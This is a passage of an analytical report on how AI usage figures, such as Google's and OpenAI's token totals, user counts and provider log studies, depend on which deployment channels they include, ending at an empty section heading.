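# Which Deployment Channels Count in AI Capability and Usage Statistics

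## Deployment channels and what a figure's boundary does

Companies that build large AI models publish figures on how much people use them, such as text processed, weekly users, revenue, and the share of conversations that concern coding. Investors, journalists and governments rely on these figures to compare companies and to judge how fast AI is spreading. Almost every figure covers only some of the routes by which a model reaches its users. In October 2025, for example, commentators widely compared the 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month that Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, reported for all the company's surfaces with 260 trillion for OpenAI. The OpenAI number appears to be the API rate that OpenAI (2025) announced, scaled up to a month, and so to exclude ChatGPT.

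A token is the small unit of text, image or sound that a model reads or writes. Griffin (2025), in *Google AI usage smashes past a Quadrillion tokens in a month*, cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English and a paragraph about 100 tokens; the US Declaration of Independence comes to 1,695. Major providers log and bill most use in tokens, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies can account for emissions from their AI use. Models split text differently, so the same page produces slightly different token counts on different models.

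Many people use a model only through its developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. Businesses often use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. A shop can add a chatbot to its website by writing software that sends each customer's question to the model over the API and displays the answer, without anyone opening the developer's app. If the software calls the developer's own service, the channel is the first-party API. The shop could also buy access to the same model from a cloud reseller, a company such as Amazon that offers the model on its own platform, bills the customer and keeps a fee. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download these open weights and run the model on their own machines without sending requests to the developer.

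### Who can see what

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* sorts corporate use by channel because a company has to know who holds the records of its AI use before it can estimate the emissions. Its channels are chat assistants, coding tools, the first-party API, cloud resale, and models that the company runs itself. The other channels are private contracts, restricted-access releases to selected organisations, and the developer's internal use.

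| Channel | Example | Who can measure the use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and tools | ChatGPT | The developer; a business customer sees part of its staff's use |
| First-party API | OpenAI's API platform | The developer, and the customer whose software makes the calls |
| Cloud resale | Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The reseller and the customer; the developer only as far as the reseller passes data on |
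| Private contract | Google Cloud's deals above $1 billion | The parties to the contract |
| Restricted-access release | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | The developer and the selected organisations |
| Open weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Whoever runs the model |
| Internal use | OpenAI's engineers working with its coding tool, Codex | The developer alone |

Some of these channels overlap. Pichai reported more cloud deals above $1 billion in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the two years before, but gave no prices or volumes for any of them. A customer with such a contract still reaches the model through an API or a cloud platform, so an analyst who adds up channels has to count each token only once. Third-party products create a similar problem. Cursor, a coding tool, sends its users' requests to models from several developers. A developer records those requests as API traffic from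 one large customer, while a survey of programmers would record them as use of a coding tool.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Such limited use adds little to a token total, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking what the most capable models are doing.

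According to the white paper, companies that rely mainly on chat assistants or coding tools can often see little or none of their own token use, because many vendors show them credits or interaction counts instead.

How much a model's developer can see of its use through cloud resale has been changing. The developer has "no view into this traffic", according to the white paper. That matches AWS's *Data protection* as it stood in April 2026: Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff run and the developer cannot enter, so the developer never receives logs, prompts or answers. By June, however, AWS's *Data retention* listed a setting under which Bedrock keeps customers' data and shares it with the model's developer, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that Amazon had broken its deal with customers.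 The setting does not start sharing for every model, and a customer can still choose zero data retention, under which Amazon neither stores requests and responses nor passes them on. So "no view" is now too strong for some models on Bedrock and about right for the rest. It was probably always too strong for volume, since a developer that takes a share of the reseller's sales presumably learns roughly how much the reseller sells, even if it learns nothing about what the customers do.

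### Coverage, and what a missing channel does to a share

The boundary of a figure is the list of channels, products, places and dates that it includes. Its coverage is the part of all use that falls inside the boundary. Write V(c) for the volume of use in channel c, and S for the set of channels that the figure includes. Then:

coverage of S = (sum of V(c) over the channels in S) ÷ (sum of V(c) over all channels)

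Many published figures are shares, such as the share of use that is coding. If x(c) is the coding share in channel c, the published number is an average over S, weighted by volume:

published share = (sum of V(c) × x(c) over S) ÷ (sum of V(c) over S)

Nothing about the omitted channels enters that second formula, neither their size nor their character.

Take an invented developer whose models handle 100 units of use:

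| Channel (invented figures) | Volume | Coding share | Coding volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| First-party API | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Cloud resale | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Internal use | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| All channels | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Coding is 40% of all use. A study of the app and the first-party API covers 70% of use and finds that coding makes up 27% of it (19 units in 70). A study of the app alone covers 40% of use and finds a coding share of 10%. Both studies could have flawless sampling and classification and still be this far from the share across all channels.

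The published share differs from the true one by the omitted fraction of use multiplied by the difference between the published share and the share in the omitted channels. The study of app and API omits 30% of use, and coding makes up 70% of that (21 units in 30). The published coding share is 27%, about 43 points lower, so the study understates coding by about 13 points (30% of 43). High coverage therefore does not guarantee a good estimate, but the app alone would give the right answer if people used the model for the same things in every channel.

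Outsiders rarely know what happens in the omitted channels, but a published coverage figure would let them put limits on a category's share of all use, which they can't do without it. If the included channels cover 70% of use and coding makes up 27% of that, coding must make up at least 19% of all use (if the omitted channels contain none) and at most 49% (if they contain nothing else). With the app alone, the limits are 4% and 64%, which leaves the share almost unknown.

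The unit of volume also affects the result. User counts cannot be added across channels the way tokens, messages and dollars can, because one person may use ChatGPT at home and a cloud-hosted model at work. A single request to an agent can trigger from 5 to more than 50 model calls, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, so a channel used mostly by agents accounts for a larger share of tokens than of requests. Internal use by the developer's own agents might account for a sizeable share of tokens but no revenue.

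### Wrong level, wrong mix, wrong trend

A reader who mistakes a partial total for the whole underestimates use. In the invented example, treating the app's 40 units as all use understates the total by a factor of 2.5. Comparing companies can compound the mistake, because their figures may have quite different boundaries. The investor Tunguz, in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, lists Google at 32.7 trillion tokens a day in July 2025 and Microsoft Foundry at 0.057 trillion in April, and gives the ratio as 574. Google's figure includes its consumer products, while Microsoft's covers one platform on which businesses build software, so the ratio does not measure how the two companies compare in AI use.

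A usage share can mislead because it depends on the mix of channels it covers, and people use different channels for different things. In 2025, coding made up about 44% of Anthropic's API traffic, compared with 36% on Claude.ai, its chat app, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. That eight-point gap is much smaller than the one in the invented example, but it is large enough that a single "coding share" for Claude means little unless the reader knows which channels it includes.

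Trends are the most misleading, because a series with a constant definition looks trustworthy. Suppose that 10 of the app's 40 units move to cloud resale while total use stays at 100. The app-only series falls by 25%, from 40 to 30, and a reader who follows only that series sees a product in decline. If those 10 units include all the app's coding, the app's coding share also drops from 10% to zero, while coding across all channels stays at 40 units. In general, the growth factor of a published total is the growth factor of all use multiplied by that of coverage, so treating published growth as growth in all use assumes that coverage stayed constant.

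In the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of what people do with its models, Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were continuing to move from Claude.ai to the first-party API. Over the same period, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic. Anyone who saw only the app's data could conclude that users were branching out, when some of the change came from programmers moving to the API. Anthropic could report the move because it had data from both channels. If those programmers had gone to a reseller whose logs Anthropic could not read, the same drop would have appeared without an explanation.

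Trout and colleagues estimated roughly how much AI use had grown since 2023 by averaging five series. These were Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on APIs, which they counted twice. The average in 2025 was 19 times its 2023 level. When they dropped one series at a time, it ranged from 15 times (without Gemini's users) to 34 times (without ChatGPT's). They noted that user counts leave out nearly all business use, and that API spending leaves out models that companies run in-house. The range reflects differences in unit as well as in channel. Their conclusion that use is growing faster than reported AI incidents held in 44 of the 45 variants they tried. When an effect is large, a poor choice of boundary can leave its direction unchanged, but estimates of how many times use has multiplied are much more sensitive to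 that choice.

### Why channels go missing

Sometimes the developer cannot see how its model is used. This is normal when customers run open weights on their own servers, where the only records are those they choose to keep. It was also true of Claude on Bedrock under the terms of April 2026, at least for what customers asked. More openness from the developer would not fill this gap, because someone else holds the data.

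In other cases the traffic runs through the provider's own systems, but a zero data retention contract bars the provider from keeping inputs and outputs. The provider can still count tokens for billing, but it cannot later sort the requests into categories such as coding and writing. A company's token total may therefore include traffic that its study of tasks leaves out, even when both figures cover the same month. On Bedrock, according to AWS, the customer chooses the retention setting for each region, account or project, so the excluded traffic may change without any decision by the developer.

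Sometimes the provider has the number but chooses not to publish it. Internal use is the clearest example, because only the developer could publish that figure. Providers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals could learn a good deal about their prices and costs from volumes by channel. But without these numbers, everyone else has to rely on guesses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* calculates the emissions of an imaginary company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, and has to assume how many tokens the model will process over its lifetime because no leading developer discloses this. Training accounts for 83% of the company's footprint if the assumed total is 10 trillion tokens, and 5% if it is 1 quadrillion.

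Outsiders who notice a missing channel usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies, and current disclosure standards do little to make developers explain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, includes indicators on the split between consumer and enterprise use and on a model's five largest enterprise users. Both cover only the distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". This limit is fair, since developers cannot report data they don't have, and a separate indicator covers which channels a developer has usage data for. But a developer with usage data only for its own app could answer the question on consumer and enterprise use in full with figures that describe only that app.

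## Token and user totals announced by companies

Google publishes figures for the number of tokens it processes per month "across our surfaces", its phrase for the products in which people use its models. In *I/O 2026*, his speech at the company's developer conference in May, Pichai (2026) put the figure at more than 3.2 quadrillion, or 3,200 trillion. The series goes back two years. The growth column below gives the compound monthly growth rate between consecutive rows.

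| Date | Tokens a month (trillions) | Growth per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | |
| May 2025 | 480 | 38% |
| July 2025 | 980 | 43% |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 10% |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 14% |

It is not entirely clear which months Google's totals cover. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* dated the 980 trillion tokens to June, citing a Google product manager and the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google gave the same number in July as its current rate. Google announced the 480 trillion before May was over, so that total may describe April, in which case Google's token use doubled in two months rather than one.

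### What lies inside Google's total

Google's announcements do not list its surfaces. The closest thing is a July 2025 remark that the company brings AI to people "through surfaces like Workspace, Chrome and more". Workspace is its office software and Chrome is its browser. The surfaces must also include the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, and presumably AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above many search results.

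Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens includes the AI summaries shown above search results, so it is misleading to describe it as customer demand, as Fortune (2026) did in May when it wrote of tokens "being gobbled up by customers". Someone who searches Google and gets a summary has not bought anything and may not have wanted the summary. Pichai uses the phrase "paid token usage" for what cloud customers consume, but he has not said how much of the total is paid.

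Google's cloud also sells access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether Google's total includes those tokens. Google also publishes open-weight models called Gemma, which people had downloaded more than 900 million times by July, according to Pichai (2026) in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The total excludes use of the downloaded copies, and the number of downloads does not show how much they are used.

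Pichai told the May conference that Google's own staff were processing more than three trillion tokens a day through the company's AI developer tools, but he did not say whether the monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion included them. They come to about 90 trillion tokens over a 30-day month, or 3% of the total, so including them would have made little difference in May. They could matter more later, because staff use had grown from half a trillion tokens a day in March.

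### Splitting off the API

Google reports the tokens that pass through its APIs separately, as a rate per minute. The May 2026 rate of 19 billion tokens a minute equals about 821 trillion over a 30-day month. If the 3,200 trillion monthly total includes this traffic, the APIs account for 26% of the total, and Google's own products and everything else account for the other 74%.

In October 2025, Pichai put "direct API use by our customers" at 7 billion tokens a minute. That comes to 302 trillion a month, or 23% of the 1,300 trillion he announced the same day. Between the two dates, API traffic grew 2.7 times, and the rest of the monthly total grew 2.4 times, from about 1,000 trillion to about 2,400 trillion. On these numbers, developers and businesses did not account for most of Google's token growth, even though Pichai singled out those two groups when he presented the total in May.

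These estimates assume that the total includes API traffic. It probably does, because Pichai followed the May total with the API rate and said that the growth reflected both Google's products and what others build. The estimates also assume that the total and the API rate cover the same weeks. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave an API rate of just over 16 billion tokens a minute. If the 3.2 quadrillion total belongs to that slightly earlier period, the API share is 22%. Finally, the estimates assume that "19 billion per minute" is an average over day and night. Google doesn't say whether it is, and if the number came from a busy hour, the monthly API volume would be lower.

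The API series has more points than the total, and more recent ones.

| Announced | API tokens a minute (billions) | Over a 30-day month (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | 302 |
| With results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 | 432 |
| With results for the first quarter of 2026 | over 16 | 691 |
| May 2026 | about 19 | 821 |
| July 2026 | about 22 | 950 |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 | 1,382 |

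The last row comes from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, a report on the third-quarter results of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By then the APIs alone were handling slightly more than all of Google's surfaces together had a year earlier. Pichai's July remarks included the API rate but no new total, so they can't be used to update the split. If the APIs still made up 26% in October, the total would have been about 5.4 quadrillion, but the API series doesn't show whether that share held.

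Google has also changed the wording it uses for its API token counts. Until spring 2026, it described the tokens as direct use by its customers, as in its *Q4 earnings call*. From May, Pichai referred only to what "our model APIs" process. In July he compared the new figure of 22 billion directly with the earlier 16 billion, and the measure may not have changed. But the newer wording, unlike the older wording, would allow Google's own use of its APIs to count.

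Google also counts its heaviest users. In October 2025, nearly 150 cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens over the previous 12 months. By May 2026 more than 375 had passed a trillion, and by July nearly 500. These counts imply a minimum total volume but give little indication of the actual total, because they don't show how far each customer exceeded the threshold. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day across all the models they use. A company that sent that much to Google would be counted once, the same as one that took a year to reach a trillion.

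### Google against OpenAI

In October 2025, commentators compared Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month with 260 trillion for OpenAI, a fifth as much. The OpenAI figure matches its API traffic alone. OpenAI's page for its developer conference that month lists "6B tokens per minute on the API platform", or 259 trillion over a 30-day month, and lists more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users separately. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's notes from the hall on October 6, also describes the 6 billion as going "through the API".

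Google's API rate from the same month is a fairer comparison. It was 7 billion tokens a minute against 6 billion, or 302 trillion a month against 259 trillion, which reduces Google's lead from 400% to 17%.

A single missing channel could reverse even a 17% lead. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and that traffic does not run on OpenAI's API platform. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft reported 50 trillion tokens in one month through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. Adding all 50 trillion to OpenAI's total would bring it to 309 trillion, just past Google's. That isn't a sound estimate, since Foundry also carries other developers' models and the figure was about half a year old by October. But it shows that the published numbers were not enough to rank the two companies' models by developer use.

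Google probably processed more tokens than OpenAI in total. To match Google's 1,300 trillion a month, OpenAI would have needed about 1,040 trillion outside its API, nearly all of it in ChatGPT. Spread over 800 million weekly users, that is 1.3 million tokens each per month, or about 43,000 a day, roughly 25 times the length of the US Declaration of Independence. That looks high for ordinary chat, even though a chatbot typically rereads the whole conversation with each new message. ChatGPT's actual total is not public.

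A company's reported growth also depends on which channel is counted. According to Willison's notes, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on stage that between 2023 and 2025, API traffic grew from 200 million to 6 billion tokens a minute, a factor of 30, while weekly ChatGPT users grew from 100 million to 800 million, a factor of eight.

### Microsoft's count, and a slip in the arithmetic

Tunguz's ratio of 574 between Google's and Microsoft Foundry's daily tokens results from an arithmetic error, regardless of which deployment channels each figure covers. Microsoft's 50 trillion tokens in a month is about 1.7 trillion a day. Tunguz treated the 1.7 trillion as a monthly figure and divided it by 30 again, getting 0.057 trillion a day. With the correct daily figure, Google's 32.7 trillion is about 20 times Microsoft's.

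The two figures also cover different months. Microsoft's number, announced in April 2025, is for March, while Google's 980 trillion dates from the summer, after its total had doubled. Using the 480 trillion that Google announced in May reduces the ratio to about ten. The remaining gap is largely due to which deployment channels each company counted. In the statement that Tunguz quotes, Microsoft properly labeled its figure, saying it was looking "narrowly at just the number of tokens served by Foundry APIs", but others left out that label when they put the figure in a table beside Google's.

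According to the same statement, Foundry processed over 100 trillion tokens in the whole quarter, so the last month accounted for about half of the total. Annualizing the quarterly figure gives about 400 trillion tokens a year, while annualizing the last month's gives 600 trillion.

Tunguz also estimated the share of AI use that runs on open-weight models, but he left out six companies that he had counted in the total. He guessed a worldwide total of 88 trillion tokens a day, made up of 33 trillion each for Google and Microsoft's cloud, 5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 2 trillion each for Together AI and five similar companies that rent out computing power for AI. He then assumed that 5% of Google's tokens came from open models, which is 1.65 trillion or 1.9% of the total, and concluded that open models account for roughly 1 to 3% of use. But Together AI had just reported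 2 trillion tokens a day of open-model traffic, more than the 1.65 trillion he had estimated for all open models. If all six of the smaller companies serve mainly open models, as Together does, his own assumptions give about 15%. That figure is also unreliable, because Tunguz admits that some of his inputs are "estimates from thin air".

### Why equal boundaries would not be enough

Even if Google and OpenAI both published totals covering every channel for the same month, a token at one company would not represent the same amount of use as a token at the other. The same is true of one company's tokens from different years.

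Hidden reasoning is probably the largest reason. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps use tokens that the user mostly never sees. The Decoder suspected that these tokens accounted for much of the jump to 980 trillion. It cited the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the version before it. If requests that made up one sixteenth of all tokens moved to a model that used 17 times as many tokens per request, the total would double with no increase in the number of requests.

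The factor of 17 comes from Artificial Analysis's tests, and everyday requests probably need less reasoning than test questions. Still, Google told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews, with more than 2 billion monthly users, now ran on Gemini 2.5, so some of its largest traffic did change model around the time the total doubled. Google also reported that daily requests to the Gemini app, which is only one of its products, had grown by more than 50% over a quarter. That is much slower than a doubling in a month or two.

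Repeated input also inflates totals. An AI agent, a program in which a model works through a task over many steps, usually sends the model everything so far at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, then makes ten calls that each write 1,000 tokens, which become part of the input to later calls. Over the ten calls the model receives 245,000 tokens and writes 10,000. Only 30,000 of these 255,000 tokens are new text, so the total is 8.5 times the amount of new text. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching (storing) the earlier part, and they generally charge less for cached input. A company that counted cached tokens would report a total several times larger for such work than one that did not. Neither Google nor OpenAI has stated in these announcements whether it counts them.

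Agents can use tokens when nobody is paying attention. At the May 2026 conference, Google introduced Gemini Spark, an assistant that works around the clock on a user's behalf, and search agents that watch for new information in the background. Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale at which people are adopting AI, but they are a worse proxy now that agents can work without a person typing each request.

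Models also convert images, audio and video into tokens, at a rate that depends on the model and its settings. Pichai said in May that people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. If each image took 1,000 tokens, a figure assumed only to show scale, they would total 50 trillion tokens, about half a day of Google's total at the May rate. Images are therefore unlikely to distort Google's total by much, though they could matter a good deal for a company whose main product makes pictures or video.

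Differences in tokenizers, which split text into tokens, also distort totals. If a new model's tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens, the developer's total rises by 20% with no change in use. This effect is small compared with those of reasoning and repeated input, and it is easier to correct because outsiders can often run the same text through both tokenizers and compare the counts. They cannot make a similar correction for reasoning or caching without the provider's records.

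### Counting users

User counts avoid the problems with token counts, but they depend on what a company counts as use and over what period. OpenAI reports weekly ChatGPT users, and Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion at the company's 2026 developer conference, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Google reports monthly users of the Gemini app. In its October 2026 earnings presentation, it reported more than one billion, up from 650 million a year earlier.

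A product's monthly user count can't be lower than its weekly count for the same period, because anyone who uses it in a given week has also used it in the month around that week. ChatGPT therefore had at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and probably more. The gap in monthly users between the two apps was at least 200 million people, and the published figures put no upper limit on it.

The period that a user total covers is easily left out. Rijo points out that Alphabet's earnings release said only that the Gemini app had "reached one billion users", while the presentation specified monthly active users. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) also left out "monthly active", so a reader could take the figure for the number of people who had ever opened the app.

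A product's growth rate over a year also depends on whether its users are counted daily or monthly. The Gemini app went from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 950 million in July 2026, a factor of 2.1. Daily users tripled over about the same time, according to Pichai, so people were coming back more often. He has not published the number of daily users, and Rijo reports that Alphabet did not publish it in October either. Requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, so requests per user roughly tripled.

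Google counted 2.5 billion monthly AI Overviews users in May 2026, more than twice ChatGPT's weekly users. People have to open ChatGPT and ask for something, while search users count as AI Overviews users when a summary appears above the links. AI Mode, Google's separate search chatbot, which people do choose to use, had one billion users. By July, Google had merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, so it may become hard to tell which of them a person used.

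User totals are also hard to interpret for assistants built into other products. Meta has built Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, where people can open it from a search bar or a button, so its user total depends on whether accidental taps count. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, including a consumer chatbot, an assistant in its office software and a tool for programmers. A Copilot total could cover one or all of these, and a person who uses two of them could count as one user or two.

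OpenAI's own definition of a user may soon become less clear. At the 2026 conference Altman presented Sign in with ChatGPT, which lets people connect their account to other companies' apps, such as the note-taking program Notion, and spend their ChatGPT allowance there. Apple's software also passes some questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI could reasonably count people who use only these routes and never open ChatGPT among its 1.2 billion users, or leave them out, and its choice would change the total without changing anyone's behaviour.

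A user count also doesn't show which model people used. Rijo reports that from October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models previously available to them, and consumers needed a paid plan to use the new Gemini 4 Argon. Alphabet did not disclose how many of the app's billion users pay, so the total doesn't show how many people use Google's most capable models.

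Companies' developer totals can be hard to compare over time because the definition of a developer changes. Google reported 9 million developers in July 2025 and 13 million in October, counting everyone who had ever built something with its models. Its figures of 8.5 million in May 2026 and just over 9 million in July counted only those building in a given month, so the lower numbers don't show a decline. OpenAI switched from a weekly count to a cumulative one. Altman compared 2 million developers a week in 2023 with 4 million in 2025 who "have built with OpenAI" at any time, so the weekly number may have doubled or hardly changed over those two years.

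### A count with a legal definition

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish, at least every six months, their average monthly number of "active recipients" in the EU over the past six months. For a search engine, an active recipient is a person who has entered a query and seen results. Under the Act's preamble, services should avoid counting someone twice for using both the website and the app, where they can tell, and may leave out bots.

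OpenAI's count under the Act covers only ChatGPT search, the feature that looks up web pages to answer a question. It also differs from the 1.2 billion figure in place, period and averaging, so neither number can be converted into the other. But the count's definition is public and stays the same from one report to the next, so readers know what has increased when the number rises.

A company also benefits from announcing a high user count at a conference, but from reporting a low one in a notice under the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform or search engine that averages 45 million or more monthly recipients in the EU can be designated as "very large" under the Act, which brings heavier duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits.

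## Studies of use drawn from a provider's own logs

Token and user totals show how much people use a model but not what they use it for. The most detailed evidence about these uses comes from providers' own logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published studies of their logs.

### From conversations to percentages

A provider chooses which accounts and dates to include, then draws a random sample of conversations from them. A language model assigns each conversation to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "writing" or "coding", and the provider publishes each category's share of the sample. The provider's staff usually don't read the conversations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that no researcher reviewed individual customers' messages for its study of companies' use of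 ChatGPT.

Anthropic takes its list of tasks from O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that each occupation involves. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 O*NET tasks on Claude.ai. The most common, "modifying software to correct errors", accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about a tenth of API records. That task belongs to O*NET's computer and mathematical occupations, so a teacher who asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet macro probably adds to the share for those occupations.

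Anthropic usually samples a million records from each channel, so the sampling error on a share of 24% is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Errors of several points can only come from how the records are labeled or which channels are included.

The labels are hard to check because privacy rules keep staff from reading the conversations and so from correcting the labelling model. For the measures it introduced in January, such as whether a conversation is for work, Anthropic compared the model's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, which it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set represents real traffic and claims only that the labels are directionally accurate.

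Changing the labelling model can also create an apparent trend. On Claude.ai, the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August and fell to 32% in November. Between August and November, Anthropic switched its labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of such switches as modest and suggests that new product features changed how people worked. That may well be right, but readers can't distinguish the two effects using the published shares.

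The unit of counting also differs between channels. Anthropic labels whole conversations on Claude.ai but single pairs of prompt and answer on the API, where requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. Ten rounds of debugging therefore count once on Claude.ai and ten times on the API. In November 2025 the labelling model judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, against 49% of API records. Anthropic thinks Claude.ai users may benefit from the chance to clarify and correct. Another likely reason for the gap is that an API record often ends before the task is finished.

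Outsiders cannot repeat these studies without the logs. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, log only the traffic that passes through them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Outsiders can choose the questions this way, but they still rely on the company for the sample.

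### Which channels each study covers

OpenAI has published *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), which covers consumers, and the 2026 study of organisations. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index was the first to include API traffic, in what Anthropic called a first-of-its-kind examination. Three more editions followed. The latest appears to be June's, since in mid-November the Index's page still gave June 26, 2026 as its last update. Anthropic also published a report on scientists, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), on November 5. *Working with AI* by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and a larger company study, *It's About Time* (2025), followed.

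| Study | Channels in | Main channels out | Dates of use | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise and education plans; API | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations |
| OpenAI, organisations | ChatGPT Enterprise, including Codex | Personal accounts; API; other plans | Organisations adopting January 2024 to March 2026 | Worker sample: 17.4 million messages, 1,764 organisations. Task sample: 8.7 million messages, 973 organisations |
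| Economic Index, September 2025 | Claude.ai consumer plans; first-party API | Cloud resale; business seats | One week in August 2025 | About 1 million from each channel |
| Economic Index, January 2026 | Claude.ai Free, Pro and Max; first-party API | Cloud resale; business seats | November 13–20, 2025 | 1 million from each channel |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | Claude.ai; first-party API | Cloud resale | February 5–12, 2026 | 1 million from each channel |
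| Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat and Cowork; Claude Code; first-party API | Cloud resale | Spring 2026 | A slice of every day's conversations |
| Anthropic, scientists | Chat and Cowork; Claude Code | Other API traffic; cloud resale | August 2 to September 30, 2026 | 207,049 sessions |
| Microsoft, *Working with AI* | Bing Copilot in the US | Microsoft 365 Copilot; GitHub Copilot | January to September 2024 | 200,000 conversations |
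| Microsoft, *It's About Time* | Consumer Copilot | Workplace Copilots | January to September 2025 | 37.5 million conversations |

None of these studies covers use of models sold through another company's cloud. The Economic Index therefore leaves out customers who buy Claude that way. Zero data retention contracts can also exclude some direct customers from any study of content.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the word "enterprise" for different channels. Anthropic calls its Claude.ai sample "consumer data" and its API sample "enterprise data". Claude seats that a firm buys for its staff appear in neither, because the January Claude.ai sample drew only on the Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's study of organisations covers that kind of seat and leaves out the API. So OpenAI's enterprise figures mostly describe employees typing into a chat window, while Anthropic's describe software calling a model.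 If coding is more common in one than in the other, the difference in channel is the first explanation to consider, before any difference between ChatGPT and Claude.

### OpenAI's consumers and its corporate customers

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, which the paper compares with 33% for Claude, but the Claude figure is a share of work-related conversations only. Since 27% of ChatGPT's consumer messages were for work, the comparable ChatGPT figure would be at most about 16%, assuming every programming message was for work. That is about half of Claude's share and about four times the 4.2% usually quoted.

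Corporate customers use ChatGPT differently. In the 2026 study, Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 60 types of task. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did "technical digital work". Those two tasks and drafting messages also accounted for large shares of all messages. Many users did market research or asked legal or tax questions, but these tasks generated few messages each.

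Writing was the largest category of work messages on consumer plans, at about 40%, and it also leads in companies. Technical work is marginal on consumer plans but among the largest uses in companies, presumably because people whose employers pay for an account do their technical work on it. The sizes of the differences between the channels are less certain, since the two studies use different lists of tasks and "technical digital work" is likely to be broader than programming. The studies can't be combined into a task mix for all of ChatGPT, because that would require the volume of each channel, and Enterprise volumes are published only as multiples of their June 2025 level.

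The task figures for companies also describe a narrower group than the study's dates suggest. Chatterji and colleagues measured each organisation in the 26th week after it adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, and their task classifier was available only from October 30, 2025. Only organisations that adopted between about May and September 2025 therefore had a classified 26th week before the data ended in March 2026. Organisations that adopted in 2024 are included in the growth figures but not in the task mix.

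Output tokens, the text that the model generates, rose sevenfold across ChatGPT Enterprise between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025. Those existing customers therefore supplied about half of the growth, and firms that joined later accounted for about 43% of the tokens in March.

Some of the half attributed to new adopters may be use that moved from another channel. The researchers count a firm's tokens only from the day it adopts Enterprise, so if its staff had been using personal accounts or a cheaper business plan, their earlier use is left out and the same use counts as growth once the firm signs up. The size of this effect cannot be measured from Enterprise logs alone, though OpenAI could presumably estimate it from its records for other plans.

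The fourfold rise among existing firms is better evidence of growing use, but it is measured in tokens rather than requests. Use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of adopters at the same time, whether they had joined in 2024 or 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues infer a common cause. That cause could be new features that people wanted or a new model that writes longer responses. Message counts for the same months would help distinguish the two.

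### The deliberate gap in OpenAI's company data

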